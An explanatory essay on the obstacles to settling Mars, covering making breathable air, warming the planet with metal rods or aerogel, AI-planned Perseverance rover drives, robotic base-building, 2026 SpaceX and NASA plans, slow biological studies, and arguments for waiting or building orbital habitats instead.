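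Making the air breathable is harder still. Splitting all the carbon dioxide in a 20-millibar atmosphere would yield less than 15 millibars of oxygen, while people at sea level on Earth breathe about 210. The rest would have to come from water or rock. An atmosphere with 200 millibars of oxygen would contain about 8 × 10¹⁷ kilograms of it. Splitting enough water to produce that much would take at least 1.4 × 10²⁵ joules, or more than 20,000 years of current world energy use. Plants could use sunlight instead, but even if they covered all of Mars and stored 1% of the sunlight it absorbs, they would need over 2,000 years. Kite and colleagues describe the build-up of oxygen as "centuries-long", which looks optimistic.

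### Warming Mars with metal dust

Warming Mars without thickening its air much may be more realistic. Kite and colleagues calculate that a warm season over large areas would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ watts of extra heating. That is roughly 700 times the power people use on Earth, so the heat has to come from the Sun.

Ansari and colleagues propose metal rods about nine micrometres long, slightly smaller than the particles in commercial glitter. The rods would let most sunlight through but block infrared radiation at wavelengths where heat now escapes to space. In their climate models, about 160 milligrams of rods above each square metre, or about 23 million tonnes over the whole planet, warm Mars by 30 °C or more, enough to melt some ice in summer. If each rod stayed in the air for ten years, factories would have to release 30 litres of metal every second to replace the ones that fell.

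The rods are over 5,000 times as effective per kilogram as the best greenhouse gases, but the method would still take about 2.5 million tonnes of metal a year. Even with the much cheaper deliveries that Kite and colleagues assume, $35 billion a year would bring less than 18,000 tonnes to Mars. The rods would have to come from mines and factories on Mars, which nobody has built.

The ten-year lifetime is only an assumption. The rods might clump together, stick to the ground or collect ice and fall as snow. Landefeld and Lesch (2026), in *3D Global Climate Simulations of Synthetic Mars Warming*, modelled a single, unreplenished release. They replaced all the natural dust in the air with aluminium particles and put a thick sheet of ice in a deep basin. Over a Martian year, the surface was about 3 °C colder on average than in a run with ordinary dust. This suggests that the warmth would not sustain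 itself if the factories stopped, but it does not refute the original proposal, which relies on continuous release. The particles in the new model also appear to be much smaller.

AI could probably use a simulator to improve the shape of the rods, as it did for the light sail. But finding out how long the rods stay up and how they affect clouds will take wind tunnels, laboratory work and small trials on Mars.

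Warming a small area of Mars needs far less industry than warming the whole planet. Kite and colleagues say that a three-centimetre layer of aerogel, a very light and transparent solid, can warm the ground beneath it by more than 60 °C. Covering a square kilometre would take 3,000 tonnes. A factory on Mars with a megawatt of solar panels might make enough to cover 0.3 square kilometres a year, if engineers can work out how to dry the material there.

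### From planning drives to building a base

AI already does a little of the work on Mars. On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, then chose waypoints for the rover to follow. Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables.

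People made only minor changes to the Mars rover route that Claude planned, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. In one narrow stretch between sand ripples, they adjusted it using photographs taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen. The engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time. This is useful but modest, because Claude did the planning on Earth, where people could check it before sending anything, and the rover could already steer around obstacles by itself using older software.

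Robots building a base would need to be much more independent. If a robot had to ask Earth for help 1,000 times during a job, and each exchange took 25 minutes, it would spend more than 17 days waiting for answers. A robot that could diagnose problems such as a stuck bolt on its own would avoid nearly all of that delay.

The greatest benefit of sending capable robots first would probably be safety. *Thermochemical process and compact apparatus for concentrating oxygen in extraterrestrial atmospheres* says that NASA and SpaceX both plan to make oxygen on Mars with an uncrewed mission before people go. Robots could also bury the living quarters, start the air system and run it for 26 months. The crew would leave Earth only if the fuel tank was full and the air was good, so an earlier failure would waste money and a launch window but kill no one.

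Today's general-purpose robots are too clumsy for this, and robots on Mars would also need spare parts. If a vital bearing broke and the robots could not make another, the project might have to wait more than two years for a replacement. Robots that could make most of their own parts would solve much of this problem, though they would probably need chips from Earth for a long time.

### Plans in late 2026

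In January 2026, ARY News' *SpaceX Mission Mars targets late 2026 for first uncrewed Starship landing* reported that SpaceX might send up to five uncrewed Starships, its largest rockets, to Mars in the launch window at the end of the year, possibly carrying humanoid robots. SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, put the chance of being ready at 50%.

In February Musk said that SpaceX had already shifted its focus to a city on the Moon. PJ Media's *Musk Shifts Gears* (2026) quotes his estimate that a lunar city might take less than 10 years, while one on Mars would take "20+ years". He reasoned that ships can leave for the Moon every 10 days and arrive in two days, so engineers can fix mistakes and try again quickly. Launch windows for Mars open only four or five times a decade. AI could help SpaceX learn more from each attempt, and the company could send several designs at once, but neither would make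 the next window open sooner. By October Starship had reached orbit but still had to demonstrate major capabilities before a Mars mission (Jones, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*).

NASA is also putting the Moon first. In March it announced a lunar base that would cost about $20 billion over seven years, along with a nuclear-powered Mars probe called Space Reactor-1 Freedom. According to NASASpaceFlight's *NASA unveils Space Reactor-1 Freedom mission to Mars in 2028* (2026), the probe would launch in December 2028, take about a year to reach Mars and drop three small helicopters to look for buried water and scout landing sites for people. Its reactor would supply ion thrusters with a little over 20 kilowatts of electricity, enough for a push of roughly one newton, about the weight of an apple. A crewed ship would need a far more powerful version.

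NASA's 2028 target for its nuclear Mars mission may slip. Universe Today's *NASA Lays Out Ambitious Plans for Moon Base and Nuclear Mars Mission* quotes the astrophysicist Katie Mack as saying that nobody she knew with relevant expertise thought the plan was "remotely plausible" on that timeline. In late November NASA was still aiming for 2028, according to The News International's *NASA's nuclear-powered journey to Mars is taking shape with new plans* (2026).

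The European Space Agency also plans to send a rover around 2028 to drill for signs of life, and China plans to try to bring back samples at about the same time. None of these missions will carry people.

### Problems that take years to observe

AI could speed up work on engines, oxygen plants, habitats and robots, because engineers can simulate most of the parts and test them quickly on Earth. It can do much less to speed up research that depends on how fast living things grow.

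| Question | How people could find out | Shortest time for one full test |
|---|---|---|
| Can a machine make enough oxygen? | Run it in a chamber on Earth, then on Mars | About a year of running |
| Does a sealed farm stay stable? | Live in one | Several years |
| Is pregnancy safe at 38% gravity? | Test animals, then people | Three weeks for a mouse, nine months for a person |
| Do children grow up healthy there? | Follow them to adulthood | Two months for a mouse, about 18 years for a person |
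| How much cancer do cosmic rays cause? | Follow exposed people | Decades |

Researchers could start studying the biology now, since a spinning laboratory in Earth orbit can reproduce Martian gravity. Mice could go through several generations in a year, and AI could detect early signs of bone or heart problems. Better models might also reduce the number of animals and people needed for the studies. But a mouse pregnancy lasts three weeks and a mouse lives two or three years, so healthy mice would not rule out a problem that takes 15 years to develop in a child.

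Ecosystems pose a similar problem, because even with AI it would take ten years to find out whether one works for ten years. A hundred sealed greenhouses could run in parallel, and AI could compare them and suggest better mixtures of species. That would be a big improvement on Biosphere 2, which was essentially a single trial.

Releasing life outside the habitats would also have to wait for a thorough search for Martian life. Kite and colleagues say there is general agreement that the search should come first, and it would require deep drilling in many places.

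### The case for waiting

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and her husband Zach, a cartoonist, make the best-known case against rushing to Mars in *A City on Mars* (2023). They started their research as enthusiasts for space settlement but came to think that advocates focus too much on rockets and too little on reproduction, farming and law. They also think Mars is a poor refuge from disaster, because even a badly damaged Earth would have air, normal gravity and soil that isn't full of toxic salts.

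Their legal worry is that a race for the best sites could set nuclear powers against each other. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans countries from claiming territory in space but has few rules for how a large settlement should work. They suggest doing decades of research first and then, if it goes well, sending a large group instead of a few people at a time.

Better AI weakens the engineering part of this argument. If robots can build a large, well-tested base cheaply, people could be ready to go much sooner than the Weinersmiths expected in 2023. AI barely affects their argument about children. It could make the legal problem worse, because countries would have less time to agree on rules before someone could build a base.

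The settlers could be machines or software minds, which would not need to farm or bear children, but this would not help anyone who wants human families to live on Mars.

The other reply is that people don't need a planet. In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed huge rotating habitats in open space, where the spin would press people against the outer wall like gravity. The radius needed is

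r = g/ω²

where g is the gravity wanted and ω is the rate of spin in radians per second. At two turns a minute, which most people can probably get used to, a habitat with a radius of about 224 metres would provide full Earth gravity. Children could then grow up at their normal weight. If the habitat were near Earth, it would also avoid the 26-month wait and the long signal delay.

But it would need a lot of shielding. A NASA-backed study in 1975 designed a ring for 10,000 people that needed about 10 million tonnes, or 1,000 tonnes per resident. Launching that from Earth would cost $1 trillion even at the $100 per kilogram that Kite and colleagues hope for, so the designers planned to use material from the Moon. Robots could do the mining. But the residents couldn't use Martian air or ice to make up for leaks, so their farm and life support would have to work even better than a Martian settlement's.
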